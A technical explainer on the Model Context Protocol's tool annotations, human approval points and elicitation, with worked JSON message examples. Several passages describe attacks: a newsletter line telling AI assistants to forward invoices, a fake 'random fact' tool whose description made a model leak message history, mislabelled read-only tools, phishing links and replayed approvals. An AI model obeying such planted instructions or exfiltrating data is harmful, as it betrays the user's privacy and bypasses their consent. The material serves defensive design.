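# Tool annotations and human approval in agent protocols

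## How agents call tools and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a language model that an application runs in a loop so that it can take actions, such as looking up a file, moving a meeting or deleting mail. The model only produces text, so another program has to carry out the action. A tool is a function that a program offers for this purpose. Often one company trains the model, another builds the application and a third writes the tool. The application then needs a way to learn what the tool will do, and the user needs a chance to refuse before it runs.

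The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for messages between such applications and tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it as an open standard in late 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Two of its features concern safety. A tool can come with annotations, which are short statements by its supplier about how it behaves, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. Either side of the connection can also pause an action until a person answers a question. These features work only if the supplier writes truthful annotations and someone shows the person the question.

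### The parties

The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat app or a code editor. It runs the model, holds the conversation and decides whether a tool call goes ahead. The host contains one client for each server, which uses the protocol to communicate with that server. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own computer or on a company's machines. The overview of the Model Context Protocol uses these three terms, but usage is loose. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) noticed in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* that people often call the whole application the "client", and the specification's own rules for "clients" frequently cover things only a host can do, such as showing a dialog.

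According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, the host is responsible for enforcing consent and handling the user's authorization decisions. The host also keeps the full conversation. A server is supposed to receive only the information it needs and have no view into the other servers.

That design protects privacy, but it also means that neither the host nor the server has all the information needed for a good decision. The host has the user's request but only the server's description of the tool. The server has the code that will run, but it receives a few arguments and doesn't see what the user asked for.

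### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected a chat app to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for their mailbox and types "delete last month's newsletters". The tool names below are invented, but the messages follow the format in MCP's *Tools* (2026).

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request, usually before the user has typed anything. The server returns the name and description of each tool, the arguments it takes and, if the developer has supplied them, its annotations. This server offers `search_messages` and `delete_messages`.
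2. The host gives the model the user's sentence along with the tool descriptions from the connected servers.
3. The model picks `search_messages` and fills in a range of dates. The host lets the call through, the client sends it, and the server searches the mailbox and returns a list of messages.
4. The host passes that list to the model, which reads the subject lines and picks `delete_messages`, with the identifiers of three messages as the argument.
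5. The host can hold this call back and show an approval prompt. If the user agrees, or if the host does not ask, the client sends the call.
6. The server deletes the messages and returns a result marked "complete". Or it first returns "input_required" with a question for the user (MCP calls this elicitation), and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.
7. The model reads the result and tells the user that the newsletters are gone.

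The message that leaves the host in step 5 is short:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_messages",
    "arguments": { "ids": ["m-1041", "m-1042", "m-1057"] }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries some metadata: the protocol version, the features the client supports and, normally, the client's name.

The model chose `delete_messages`, not the user or the developers of the chat app. The maintainers call tools "model-controlled" for this reason. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each call to an outside library into the code, where a reviewer can find it. Majeed and colleagues stress that the model instead decides during the conversation which tools to call and when, and that the host's developers have to add any human control over those calls.

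### Where a person can step in

There are five places on this path where a person can intervene.

| Point | When it comes | Who controls it | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a server | Before any request | The host, through its settings or a configuration file | Keep the server out, or give it access to less |
| Setting an allow list | Before any request | The host | Switch tools off, or let them run without asking |
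| Approving a call | After the model has picked a tool, before the server hears of it | The host | Refuse the call |
| Answering a server's question | While the server is handling the call | The server decides whether to ask; the host displays the question | Decline, and so stop the action |
| Reviewing a log | Afterwards | The host, and the server for its own records | Notice the damage and perhaps undo it |

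Decisions made at installation can limit what an agent does later. A user who grants the mailbox server permission only to read has ruled out deletion whatever the model does, provided the mail provider enforces the limit. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification also allows a server to list only the tools that the user's permissions cover. But the person installing a server has little help in judging it. Package managers, which fetch software libraries for developers, handle much of the work of declaring and trusting a library, and Majeed and colleagues point out that MCP has no equivalent layer. MCP also allows a server's tools to change over time, so a server that offered two harmless tools when the user installed it in January may offer a third in June that the user has not seen.

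With an allow list, the user decides once, in advance, whether a tool is acceptable in general ("searching my mail is fine"). An approval prompt asks the user about a single call and its arguments, at a moment when they probably want to get on with something else. Hosts can combine the two. Majeed and colleagues describe 5ire, a desktop assistant that asks before each tool call and lets the user answer always, never or only this once. Clicking "always" effectively adds the tool to an allow list, so later calls to it go through without the user seeing them.

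The host's developers decide when a person can step in, except at step 6, where the server asks the user a question. A careful server developer can have the server ask "Delete 3 messages?" even if the host would have allowed the call without asking, but the developer of a malicious server will leave the question out. Logs record a call only after it has happened, so they can't prevent it, but a log may be enough for a deletion that the mail provider can reverse within thirty days.

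A guide to servers from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists four features that applications can implement: a display of available tools, approval dialogs, settings that pre-approve safe operations, and activity logs. MCP does not require a host to offer all of them.

### Three ways a call can go wrong

The simplest failure is a mistake by the model, with no attacker involved. The user, writing on March 3, means February, but the model searches the last thirty days, or it mistakes a bank's monthly statement for a newsletter. The server has described its tools truthfully, and an annotation that marks `delete_messages` as destructive gives the host a good reason to ask the user for approval. Whether asking helps depends on what the prompt displays. The user can't recognize the messages from three identifiers like "m-1041", but with three subject lines they might notice the bank statement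 before it is deleted.

In the second case, one of the newsletters contains a line telling AI assistants to forward the latest invoices to an outside address, and the model does so after reading it in the search results. This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text in a page, message or tool output as an instruction. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes the same route through customer support tickets, email and issue trackers, where strangers can write and agents read. The attacker is the newsletter's author, and the server is still not at fault, since it returned the mail exactly as it arrived. An approval prompt should work better than in the first case, because sending invoices has nothing to do with deleting newsletters and an attentive user may notice.

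The third threat is that a server's developer, or someone who has broken into the server, uses it to make false statements. For example, the developer could label `search_messages` as read-only when the tool actually copies every message it finds to the developer's machine. Even if the host shows the user exactly what it is about to send, and the user reads it carefully before agreeing, that approval covers only the request. The copying happens afterwards inside the server, where the host cannot see it.

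Real attacks can combine a server that misrepresents its tool with prompt injection. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes a 2025 demonstration in which researchers built a tool that posed as a "random fact of the day" service. The tool's description contained instructions to the model, which followed them and leaked the user's message history through a different tool that the user had also approved. Keeping the servers separate did not help, because the model reads the descriptions from all of them.

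Majeed and colleagues distinguish three routes to an unwanted call: injected instructions, a compromised server and an unexpected decision by the model. The distinction is useful because truthful annotations can help the host identify calls that deserve a second look in the first and third cases, but a compromised server can supply false annotations as part of its attack.

### What a specification can require

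The MCP specification uses the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY as defined in RFC 2119 (Bradner, 1997), but only when they appear in capitals. RFC 2119 is a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but an implementer has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks something optional.

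The overview of the Model Context Protocol states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but under the document's own rule this is not a formal requirement, because "must" is in lower case. The capitalized wording on the tools page is weaker. A person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call, and applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts. A host can therefore run every call without asking and still conform, if its developers had a valid reason and weighed it. The page is stricter about annotations, which clients MUST treat as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, so a host that relies on annotations from an untrusted server does not conform.

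A MUST for approval prompts would require developers to include them, but MCP would have no way to check whether they had. The message shown above has fields for the tool's name and arguments, but none that records whether a person saw them. The maintainers could add one, but the host would fill it in, and the server could not verify it. Similarly, when a server sends the user a question, it cannot tell whether a person gave the answer it receives.

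Majeed and colleagues found that one application, NextChat, passes the model's request straight to the server and writes a line in a log. Another, ChatMCP, first opens a dialog that the user can close only by choosing to allow or cancel. The server receives the same kind of request whether a user approved it in ChatMCP or NextChat sent it without approval. The maintainers acknowledge in the overview that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

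Agent protocols sometimes require a dialog. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says that proxy servers, which sit between MCP clients and another company's service, MUST show a consent page that names the client and lists the access it requests. Reviewers can check code against such a rule, and customers can write it into contracts. Finding out whether anyone follows it requires inspecting the software.

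### The revisions of MCP

The wording of these rules varies between revisions of the Model Context Protocol. The maintainers name each revision after the date of its last incompatible change, and five revisions matter here.

- Model Context Protocol 2024-11-05, the first, already had the SHOULD about a human in the loop but no tool annotations.
- Model Context Protocol 2025-03-26 added the annotations.
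- Model Context Protocol 2025-06-18 added elicitation, the server's question to the user.
- Model Context Protocol 2025-11-25 let a server send the user to a web address to answer, and let models use tools during sampling, the feature by which a server asks the host's model to generate text.
- Model Context Protocol 2026-07-28, the current revision, replaced requests that servers started themselves with the "input required" reply of step 6, and deprecated sampling.

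## The specification's hints about what a tool does

A tool's annotations form a single object in the server's list of tools. It has room for a display title and four yes-or-no statements about behavior, which the maintainers call hints, and every part of it is optional. A mail server might describe its deletion tool like this (the description and the list of arguments are left out):

```json
{
  "name": "delete_mail",
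  "title": "Delete mail",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

MCP also uses the name "annotations" for a second kind of object, which servers attach to content such as text and images. These annotations record the content's intended audience, priority and date of last change, and do not describe what a tool does.

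### Four hints and a title

The Model Context Protocol schema reference, which lists every type of message, defines the four hints roughly as follows.

| Hint | If true | If false | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify it | Counts as false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates | The tool makes only additive updates | Counts as true |
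| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | A repeat may have a further effect | Counts as false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | The tool works in a closed domain | Counts as true |

Programmers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not, because each repetition raises the setting again. The schema's example of an open-world tool is a web search, and its example of a closed one is a tool that stores an assistant's memories.

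`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything and has no added effect when repeated. The four yes-or-no fields therefore give ten distinct descriptions rather than sixteen, with two for read-only tools and eight for tools that write. A host has to check `readOnlyHint` first. If it checked only `destructiveHint`, it would by default treat a search tool without that hint as destructive. In *MCP Tool Annotations*, Nuri (2025) describes a server he works on for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. He marks its read-only tools as non-destructive anyway, to make the intent explicit.

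The `title` is a readable name for people, such as "Helm: List" instead of `helm_list`. Since the 2025-06-18 revision, a tool can also have a title outside its annotations. Hosts should display that title if there is one, otherwise the title in the annotations, and otherwise the bare name. The Model Context Protocol blog considers a title useful even from an untrusted server, because the worst outcome is a bad display name. That seems to understate the risk when the title appears in an approval prompt, since someone asked to approve "Tidy inbox" may not realize that the tool deletes mail.

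### Tools without labels

A host that follows the defaults must assume that an unlabelled tool may change things, destroy data and reach the outside world, and that it is unsafe to repeat. The Model Context Protocol blog calls this "deliberately cautious". The maintainers made annotations optional to keep servers easy to write, and accepted that coverage would be uneven. The project's own example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the maintainers merged *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026).

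With these defaults, a developer who forgets to label a deletion tool only causes some extra prompts for the user, whereas the opposite defaults would have exempted the tool from approval. As Nuri puts it, leaving out a hint never makes a tool look safer than it is, provided the host follows the defaults (not every host does). The defaults also make some coding errors harmless. For example, version 1 of the Python software kit silently accepts `read_only_hint` but sends it under a name that hosts don't recognize, so the host treats the tool as unlabelled and asks for approval more often than it needs to.

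Because the defaults are the cautious values, `destructiveHint: true` adds no information for a host that follows them. Only labels that make a tool look safer can change the host's behavior. The blog's advice to server developers covers only these labels: `readOnlyHint: true` for read-only tools, `destructiveHint: false` for additive ones and `openWorldHint: false` for closed ones. So the defaults protect users when a developer forgets to label a tool, but a dishonest developer can override them by writing `readOnlyHint: true`.

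### Labels for a mail server

Suppose a mail provider runs an MCP server in its own data center and offers four tools. Its developer could label them this way:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | true | false (ignored) | true (ignored) | true |
| `create_draft` | false | false | false | false |
| `delete_mail` | false | true | true | false |
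| `send_mail` | false | false | false | true |

If the host trusts the server, it can run `search_mail` without asking. The developer has set `openWorldHint` to true because anyone can write to the mailbox, so the host can check the results for instructions planted by strangers. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, `openWorldHint` matters as much after a call as before it, while the other three hints mostly help a host decide whether to ask before a call.

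`create_draft` adds an unsent message and overwrites nothing. The documentation for Nuxt, a website framework, recommends the same four values for any tool that creates a record. A host could let the call through, or ask the user for approval without showing a warning. It should not repeat the call automatically after an error, because the user might end up with two drafts.

For `delete_mail`, the host can show a warning that lists the messages, and it can safely retry. Retries matter more since July 2026, because the current revision of the Model Context Protocol no longer lets a client resume a broken response, so the client has to send the call again as a new request. A second request to delete message m-1041 does no harm because the message is already gone. Whether a retry is safe depends on the arguments the tool takes. A tool that deleted "the ten oldest messages" would delete ten more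 each time, so its developer should set `idempotentHint` to false.

`send_mail` puts a message in the recipient's inbox and a copy in the sender's own folder. It removes nothing, so the schema defines it as additive and `destructiveHint` is false. Repeating the call sends the message again, so the host should not retry without asking the user. The tool is also labeled open-world, which is a reason for the host to point out that the message is leaving the user's account.

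All these hints describe the tool, not the individual call. `delete_mail` has the same hints whether the model passes it one newsletter or every message since 2009. Nuri advises developers to take a tool that reads or writes depending on its arguments and split it in two, so that the host can skip the approval prompt for the one that only reads. Splitting helps less with a tool like `delete_mail`, where the danger grows with the number of messages.

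### Additive actions that nobody can undo

Under `destructiveHint`, deleting an email counts as destructive but sending one does not, even though a mail provider can often restore a deleted message and an email that has reached a stranger can't be taken back. A host that warned only about tools with `destructiveHint: true` would warn the user before the model deleted a recoverable newsletter, but not before it emailed out their bank details.

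The schema's distinction concerns what happens to existing data, and none of the hints covers whether anyone can reverse the action.

The server that Nuri describes shows the same gap. In his test it offered 23 tools. One setting hides the tools labelled destructive and leaves 17. Another hides every tool that isn't read-only and leaves 15. Only the second setting hides `pods_run`, which starts a new program on the cluster, and `helm_install`, which installs a software package there. Both are additive, and an operator who had switched off "destructive" tools might be surprised that an agent could still use them.

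Published guides also disagree about what counts as "destructive". Nuri includes overwriting data. Nuxt's example sets `destructiveHint` to false for a tool that updates a record, although an update normally replaces existing data. Nuri's reading fits the schema better, because false there means that the tool makes only additive updates. But a host connected to servers from developers who use different definitions can't determine which one a given label reflects.

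A host that asks for approval before every call that isn't read-only would ask before `send_mail`, but also before every draft. It could instead ask only when a tool both writes and reaches the open world, which would cover `send_mail` but not `create_draft`. The developer could also leave `destructiveHint` at true on `send_mail` to make a warning more likely, although this doesn't fit the literal definition. Nuri generally advises being conservative when in doubt, and here that would probably serve users better than the literal label.

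### What a read-only tool can expose

`search_mail` doesn't change the mailbox, but it gives the model access to private emails, along with any text that strangers have sent. `readOnlyHint` doesn't address either problem, and no hint marks data as confidential.

Nuri gives examples from his own server. Some of its read-only tools can return passwords and keys stored in the cluster, or program logs that contain text an attacker wrote. Another, `configuration_view`, returns the credentials for the cluster itself. An agent that can also run commands on the user's computer could use those credentials to make changes, even though every MCP tool it called was truthfully labelled read-only.

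The risk of a search tool depends on which other tools the agent has. On its own, `search_mail` can expose the model to an injected instruction but gives it no way to send anything out. If the agent also has `send_mail`, perhaps from a different server, the injected instruction could cause it to send private mail to an attacker. The Model Context Protocol blog uses almost the same example to argue that annotations on a single tool can't capture this kind of risk, because it depends on the whole session. A host can detect some of this risk itself, for instance by checking whether a session combines tools that read private data with tools that communicate externally. `openWorldHint` helps identify the tools that communicate externally, but the host needs something other than the hints to identify those that read private data. Contributors have proposed labels for sensitive data and untrusted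 output, but the maintainers had accepted none by October 2026.

### What counts as an open world

The table above assumes that the mail provider runs the server. If the user runs the same program on a laptop, it reaches the mailbox over the internet, so the mailbox looks like an external entity. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. A developer who used the second meaning would set `openWorldHint` to true on all four tools. `create_draft` and `send_mail` differ only in that hint, so a host could no longer tell them apart by their labels.

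Nuri marks a tool that lists the software in a Kubernetes cluster as open-world, but says this is a judgment call. He notes that OpenAI's reference for plugin developers takes a narrower view, in which a private workspace is not open merely because it is hosted on someone else's machines. A mailbox is arguably a private workspace too, so under this view `search_mail` would lose its open-world label, even though the messages it returns can come from anyone who knows the address.

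One problem with this hint is that it covers both whether a tool brings in outsiders' text and whether it sends the user's data out. `search_mail` mainly does the first and `send_mail` the second, but both get the same label. The blog recommends that hosts treat anything a tool classes as external as a possible source of untrusted content, which is a sensible precaution but addresses only incoming text.

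### How the rule on trust is worded

The Model Context Protocol specification contains two differently worded warnings against relying on false hints. According to the tools page, clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". According to a comment in the schema, clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

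Only the rule on the tools page is binding, but it covers what a host should believe and doesn't prohibit any action. The schema comment does describe an action to avoid, but its "should" is in lower case, so it isn't binding. The two passages also treat unfamiliar servers differently. Under the tools page's rule, a server the host knows nothing about is untrusted by default. The comment applies only to "untrusted servers", and a host's developers could argue that a server they have never examined isn't yet untrusted.

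A host can comply with both texts by ignoring the hints from any server it doesn't trust and applying the worst-case defaults for unlabelled tools. Under a strict reading of the schema comment, a host couldn't even use an unknown server's "destructive" label as a reason to show a warning. This makes no difference in practice, because the host would already assume the tool was destructive.

Neither passage defines a trusted server. The rule lets a host's developers trust every installed server, or only those from a list of approved companies. During the original review, the maintainers disagreed about whether hints are worth having when a host can't rely on them. They agreed to let each host's developers decide how much weight to give the hints.

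Even a trusted server's hints can be wrong. According to the schema comment, no server's hints, including the title, are guaranteed to describe a tool faithfully. An honest developer can mislabel a tool, or change what it does in a new version and forget to update the label.

### The July 2026 schema and the hint that became a field

The current revision did not change the hints. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a set of Python data types generated from the new schema, keeps the title field, the four hints, their defaults, the dependency on `readOnlyHint` and the warning about untrusted servers. The protocol's changelog lists no change to them, and Nuri confirmed in October 2026 that the five fields and their defaults were still in place.

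The maintainers moved a proposed annotation, `taskHint`, into a separate field called `execution`. It concerned tasks, a way to run a long operation in which the server replies at once with a reference number and the client collects the result later. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, they moved it because information about execution isn't really a hint about behavior. Bansal and Chang (2025) had made a similar distinction in *SEP-1686*, the original proposal for tasks (a SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the document by which contributors propose changes to MCP). They argued that task information affects how the client gets the result, not what the request does. They also noted that an annotation could warn of a long wait but wouldn't let the client check on progress.

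The new field also set requirements for clients, which a hint does not. Its one setting, `taskSupport`, could be "forbidden", "optional" or "required". According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for C# developers, a client must not call a "forbidden" tool as a task and must call a "required" tool as one. If a server gave the wrong value, calls to its tools would probably fail, whereas a server with a false `readOnlyHint` still works and produces no error message.

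The `execution` field was part of tool definitions for only one revision. The tools page of Model Context Protocol (2025) listed it alongside `annotations`. Clients had to fetch the list of tools before they knew whether they could request a task. SEP-2663, the Model Context Protocol proposal that replaced this arrangement, called it fragile. Since July 2026, tasks have been an optional extension. The client declares that it can handle tasks, and the server decides for each call whether to use one.

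## Servers that ask the user a question during a task

A tool's annotations are the same whether a call deletes an abandoned test project or the code behind a company's website. The server can often distinguish the two, because it receives the arguments and can look up what they refer to. Elicitation lets the server send the user a question through the host before it carries out the call. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two ways to ask: a form that the host displays, and a link to a web page.

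### Forms and links

In form mode, the server sends a message and a schema that lists the fields the user should fill in. A field can take text, a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. The maintainers wanted to keep the forms simple, so the schema must be flat, meaning that a field can't contain other fields. The server can also set limits, such as requiring text to be an email address, and the host can check the answers against them before sending.

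The host receives everything the user types into a form, so servers MUST NOT use forms to ask for passwords, access keys or payment credentials, although they may ask for a name or an email address. Servers MUST use URL mode for secrets. In this mode, the user opens a web page and types the secret there, so neither the host nor the model receives it. A server can also use URL mode to take a payment or to get the user's permission to access another company's service.

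| | Form mode | URL mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A form that the host builds from the schema | A request to open a web address, then the page |
| Path of the answer | Through the host to the server | From the browser to the website |
| Typical use | Choices, missing details, confirmations | Passwords, keys, payments, access to other services |
| Meaning of "accept" | The user submitted the form | The user agreed to open the page |

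The host reports one of three outcomes. "Accept" means the user agreed, "decline" means they refused, and "cancel" means they made no choice, perhaps because they closed the dialog or the browser failed to load the page. The specification suggests that a server might offer alternatives after a "decline" and ask again later after a "cancel". For a deletion, the server should treat both as a no. django-stateless-mcp's *Recipe*, a guide for developers who build servers with the web framework Django, advises treating anything except an explicit "accept" as a no.

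Hosts MUST make clear which server is asking, offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and let users review and change a form before sending it. Servers MUST handle refusals and failures, and can only use the modes the host declares with each request.

Default values in the forms work against confirmation. Every field can have one, and hosts that support defaults SHOULD fill them in before the user sees the form. This is convenient for a delivery date, but if a server developer sets a "Delete permanently?" box to yes by default, the user only has to click submit to confirm the deletion.

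### Earlier versions

In the June 2025 version of MCP, servers could only ask users questions through forms. The server sent each form to the client as a new request while still working on the original one, then waited for the reply. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, developers commonly kept a connection open and held the unfinished work in the server's memory while the user answered. This is awkward for a company that runs its server on many machines, because the answer has to reach the machine that sent the form.

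*Elicitation* (2025), part of the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 revision, added URL mode, in which the server gives the user a link to a web page. Each link had an identifier, and the server could notify the client when the user had finished on the page. According to its July 2026 changelog, the protocol dropped the identifier and the notification because servers may no longer start requests. Instead, the client repeats the call with the answer attached, which the maintainers call a multi round-trip request.

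### Deleting a repository, message by message

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to clean up old projects, and the model decides to delete a repository, the store that holds a project's code and its history. The names below are invented, but the messages follow Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, with the metadata left out. The client first sends an ordinary call:

```json
{
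  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 11,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_repository",
    "arguments": { "repository": "acme/old-website" }
  }
}
```

The server deletes nothing yet. It replies that it needs input:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 11,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_name": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
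        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "This deletes acme/old-website and its history. Type old-website to confirm.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "name": { "type": "string" } },
            "required": ["name"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k7Qx...f3Zw"
  }
}
```

That reply ends the first request. The server can then discard its state for that request, because everything it needs to continue is in `requestState`, an opaque string. The client MUST NOT read or change this string and MUST send it back.

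The host shows the form, the user types the name, and the client repeats the call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_repository",
    "arguments": { "repository": "acme/old-website" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_name": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "name": "old-website" }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k7Qx...f3Zw"
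  }
}
```

The call has a new `id`, because the protocol treats it as an independent request. Any of the company's machines can handle it. The server checks `requestState`, compares the typed name with the argument, deletes the repository and reports the result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Deleted acme/old-website." }
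    ]
  }
}
```

If the user declines, the client repeats the call with "decline" in place of "accept", and the server should answer that it has cancelled the deletion. If the client never calls again, the repository is not deleted. If the user mistypes the name, the server can send another "input_required" reply. The specification allows a server to keep asking until it has the information it needs and doesn't limit how many times it can ask, so a badly designed server could continue until an annoyed user gives in.

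### What goes into requestState

The server uses `requestState` to match the answer to its question, but the client holds the string in the meantime, and someone could alter it there. Under the specification, servers are to treat the string as attacker-controlled. If it affects what the server permits or does, the server MUST protect it, for example by adding a code computed with a secret key, and MUST reject any string that fails the check.

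This protection shows that the server wrote the string, but an attacker could still reuse a genuine one. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore says that servers SHOULD put three more facts inside and verify them when the string comes back. For the repository, the contents might look like this before the server protects them:

```json
{
  "user": "user-5521",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T14:10:00Z",
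  "method": "tools/call",
  "digest": "9f2c...41ab"
}
```

- The user's identity stops someone who finds the string, perhaps in a log file, from presenting it under a different account.
- The expiry time limits how long an approval stays usable. A confirmation from Monday shouldn't delete anything on Friday.
- The digest is a short fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments, and it changes if anyone changes them. Without it, a faulty or malicious client could obtain a string for `old-website` and attach it to a request to delete `payroll`. Comparing the typed name with the argument offers some protection here, but a plain yes-or-no question has no such check.

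If the same user sends the same request twice before the expiry time, all of these checks pass both times. Suppose the server deletes `old-website` at 14:01, a colleague creates a new repository with the same name at 14:05, and a delayed copy of the approved request arrives at 14:06. The server would then delete the new repository, which nobody had agreed to.

A server that can act only once per approval therefore MUST enforce this limit itself. It could put a random number in each `requestState` and record used numbers in a database. That brings back some of the shared storage that the July 2026 design otherwise lets servers do without, and a developer who follows only the basic example might easily leave out the check.

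### Approval followed by a second call

When a user clicks "confirm", the client sends the whole call again, though the user probably imagines that a paused action continues. According to the Django guide, the tool's code runs from top to bottom both times. If `delete_repository` emailed all contributors before asking for confirmation, they would get the email twice, even if the user declined. Developers therefore have to put the question before any step with lasting effects.

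If the connection breaks after the server has acted on the second call but before its reply arrives, the client doesn't know whether the action took place. If the call was to create a paid database project, sending it again might create two and charge the user for both. The server can use `idempotentHint` to indicate to the host whether a repeat is safe, but the hint doesn't prevent duplicates.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) drew attention to repeated messages two months before the July revision. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) says that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP" but is left to JSON-RPC, the message format that MCP uses, and to the specifications of message queues. In practice, the responsibility falls on client developers, who may implement idempotency badly or overlook it.

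The NSA based this warning on the November 2025 revision and was mainly concerned with attackers who replay messages or take over a session. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* applies the warning to the new design, where resuming after a question is itself a retry. That seems right, and it makes the warning more relevant than when it was published. JSON-RPC is little help in recognizing a retry, since it identifies a request by its `id` and the repeated call has to carry a new one.

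The NSA also recommended expiry times, protection against replay, and signatures that tie a request to its time and context. The July 2026 rules for `requestState` come close to these recommendations, but most of the rules are only recommended (SHOULD), and they don't cover calls where the server asks no question.

The user may already have approved the first `delete_repository` call in the host's own prompt before the server asks its question. *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, a Model Context Protocol page about the official Ruby software kit, describes a client that collects the user's answer and repeats the call automatically inside the same function. A host that shows its prompt before using this function would therefore ask for approval only once. This is reasonable as long as the arguments stay the same, and it spares the user a third dialog after the host's prompt and the server's question.

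### Questions from background tasks

When a task runs in the background, the server can't attach a question to its reply to the original call, because it has already sent that reply with a reference number. Under the current Model Context Protocol rules, it also can't start a request itself. It can ask only when the client next contacts it about the task. The client then has to send the answer in a further message about the same task, since repeating the original call could start the job again.

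A task can sit idle because nobody has seen the server's question. The user may have started the task an hour ago and moved on to other work, so "Overwrite the existing table?" may mean little to them when they see it. The server should include in the message which task the question belongs to and what prompted it.

### What an "accept" proves

By definition, "accept" means the user explicitly approved. But the server receives only that word and the contents of the form, which don't show whether a person or a program supplied them. With the Ruby kit, the host's developer registers a function to handle questions. That function could open a dialog or return a fixed answer, and the server would receive the same message either way. The multi round-trip specification says the client gathers the information "from the user or other sources", which might include another agent further up a chain.

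Existing products can answer a server's questions without asking the user. The Django guide notes that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can set up hooks, which are small programs that run at fixed points, to answer for them. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting in OpenAI's command-line coding agent that rejects every question without showing it. A "decline" response therefore doesn't establish that the user objected.

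Asking for the repository's name makes it harder for a person to click through without reading, but it does not stop a program, which can copy the name from the call's arguments. A form also cannot establish who is answering. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server must not accept a typed statement such as "I am joe@example.com" as identification.

Anthropic's Claude Code offers a partial remedy. According to its documentation, a hook can't skip the approval prompt for a tool that the server has marked as requiring user interaction, because Claude Code can't confirm that the hook collected that interaction. The mark covers the host's prompt, not the server's own question, and it works only if the host honors it.

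In URL mode, "accept" proves even less, since it only means that the user agreed to open the page. They may close it without paying or logging in. The client doesn't receive the outcome directly. It repeats the call, and the server checks its own records to see whether the user has finished. If they haven't, the server can return another "input_required" reply. However, the web page can supply better evidence than a form, because its developer can require a login or a fingerprint there, and the host never handles that exchange. For an action as serious as deleting a company's main repository, moving the confirmation to such a page may be worth the inconvenience.

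None of this constrains a dishonest developer, who can leave the question out or have the server ask "Remove one unused draft?" and delete the repository after the user agrees. The host has to show which server is asking, but it can't verify that the message describes what the server will do.

The Django guide describes annotations as hints and elicitation as "the enforcement". This is accurate when the model calls `delete_repository` by mistake or because of an injected instruction, since an honest server's code won't delete anything without an "accept". However, a person is involved only if the host shows someone the question.

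### Links and phishing

A malicious server can easily send users a link to a fake login page. Hosts MUST show the full address and get explicit consent before opening a link, and they MUST NOT fetch the page in advance. They SHOULD highlight the domain, since an address that begins with "github.com.login.example" belongs to whoever owns login.example. They SHOULD also warn about suspicious addresses, such as those that use Punycode, an encoding for non-Latin letters that attackers can use to imitate familiar names with lookalike characters.

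The host has to open the page in a browser view that neither it nor the model can inspect. On an iPhone, the specification allows Apple's SFSafariViewController but not WkWebView. Web addresses elsewhere in a question SHOULD NOT be clickable, so that a link in a form's message can't bypass the consent step. Servers MUST NOT put personal information in the address or send an address that already gives access to a protected resource, because anyone who obtained it could use it.

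A link from an honest server can also be dangerous if the wrong person opens it. The specification describes an attack by a user called Alice:

1. Alice asks the server to do something that requires access to another company's service, and the server generates a link for granting that access.
2. Instead of opening the link, she sends it to Bob, who uses the same server.
3. Bob recognizes the server, assumes that he is connecting his own account, and agrees.
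4. The server stores the access to Bob's account under Alice's name.

Bob would have seen a genuine address and consent page, so checking the domain more closely wouldn't have helped him. The server MUST check that the person who opens the link is the one who started the request. It can first send the browser to its own page, compare the logged-in user with the user of the MCP client, and only then send the browser on to the other company.

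### Which hosts can ask

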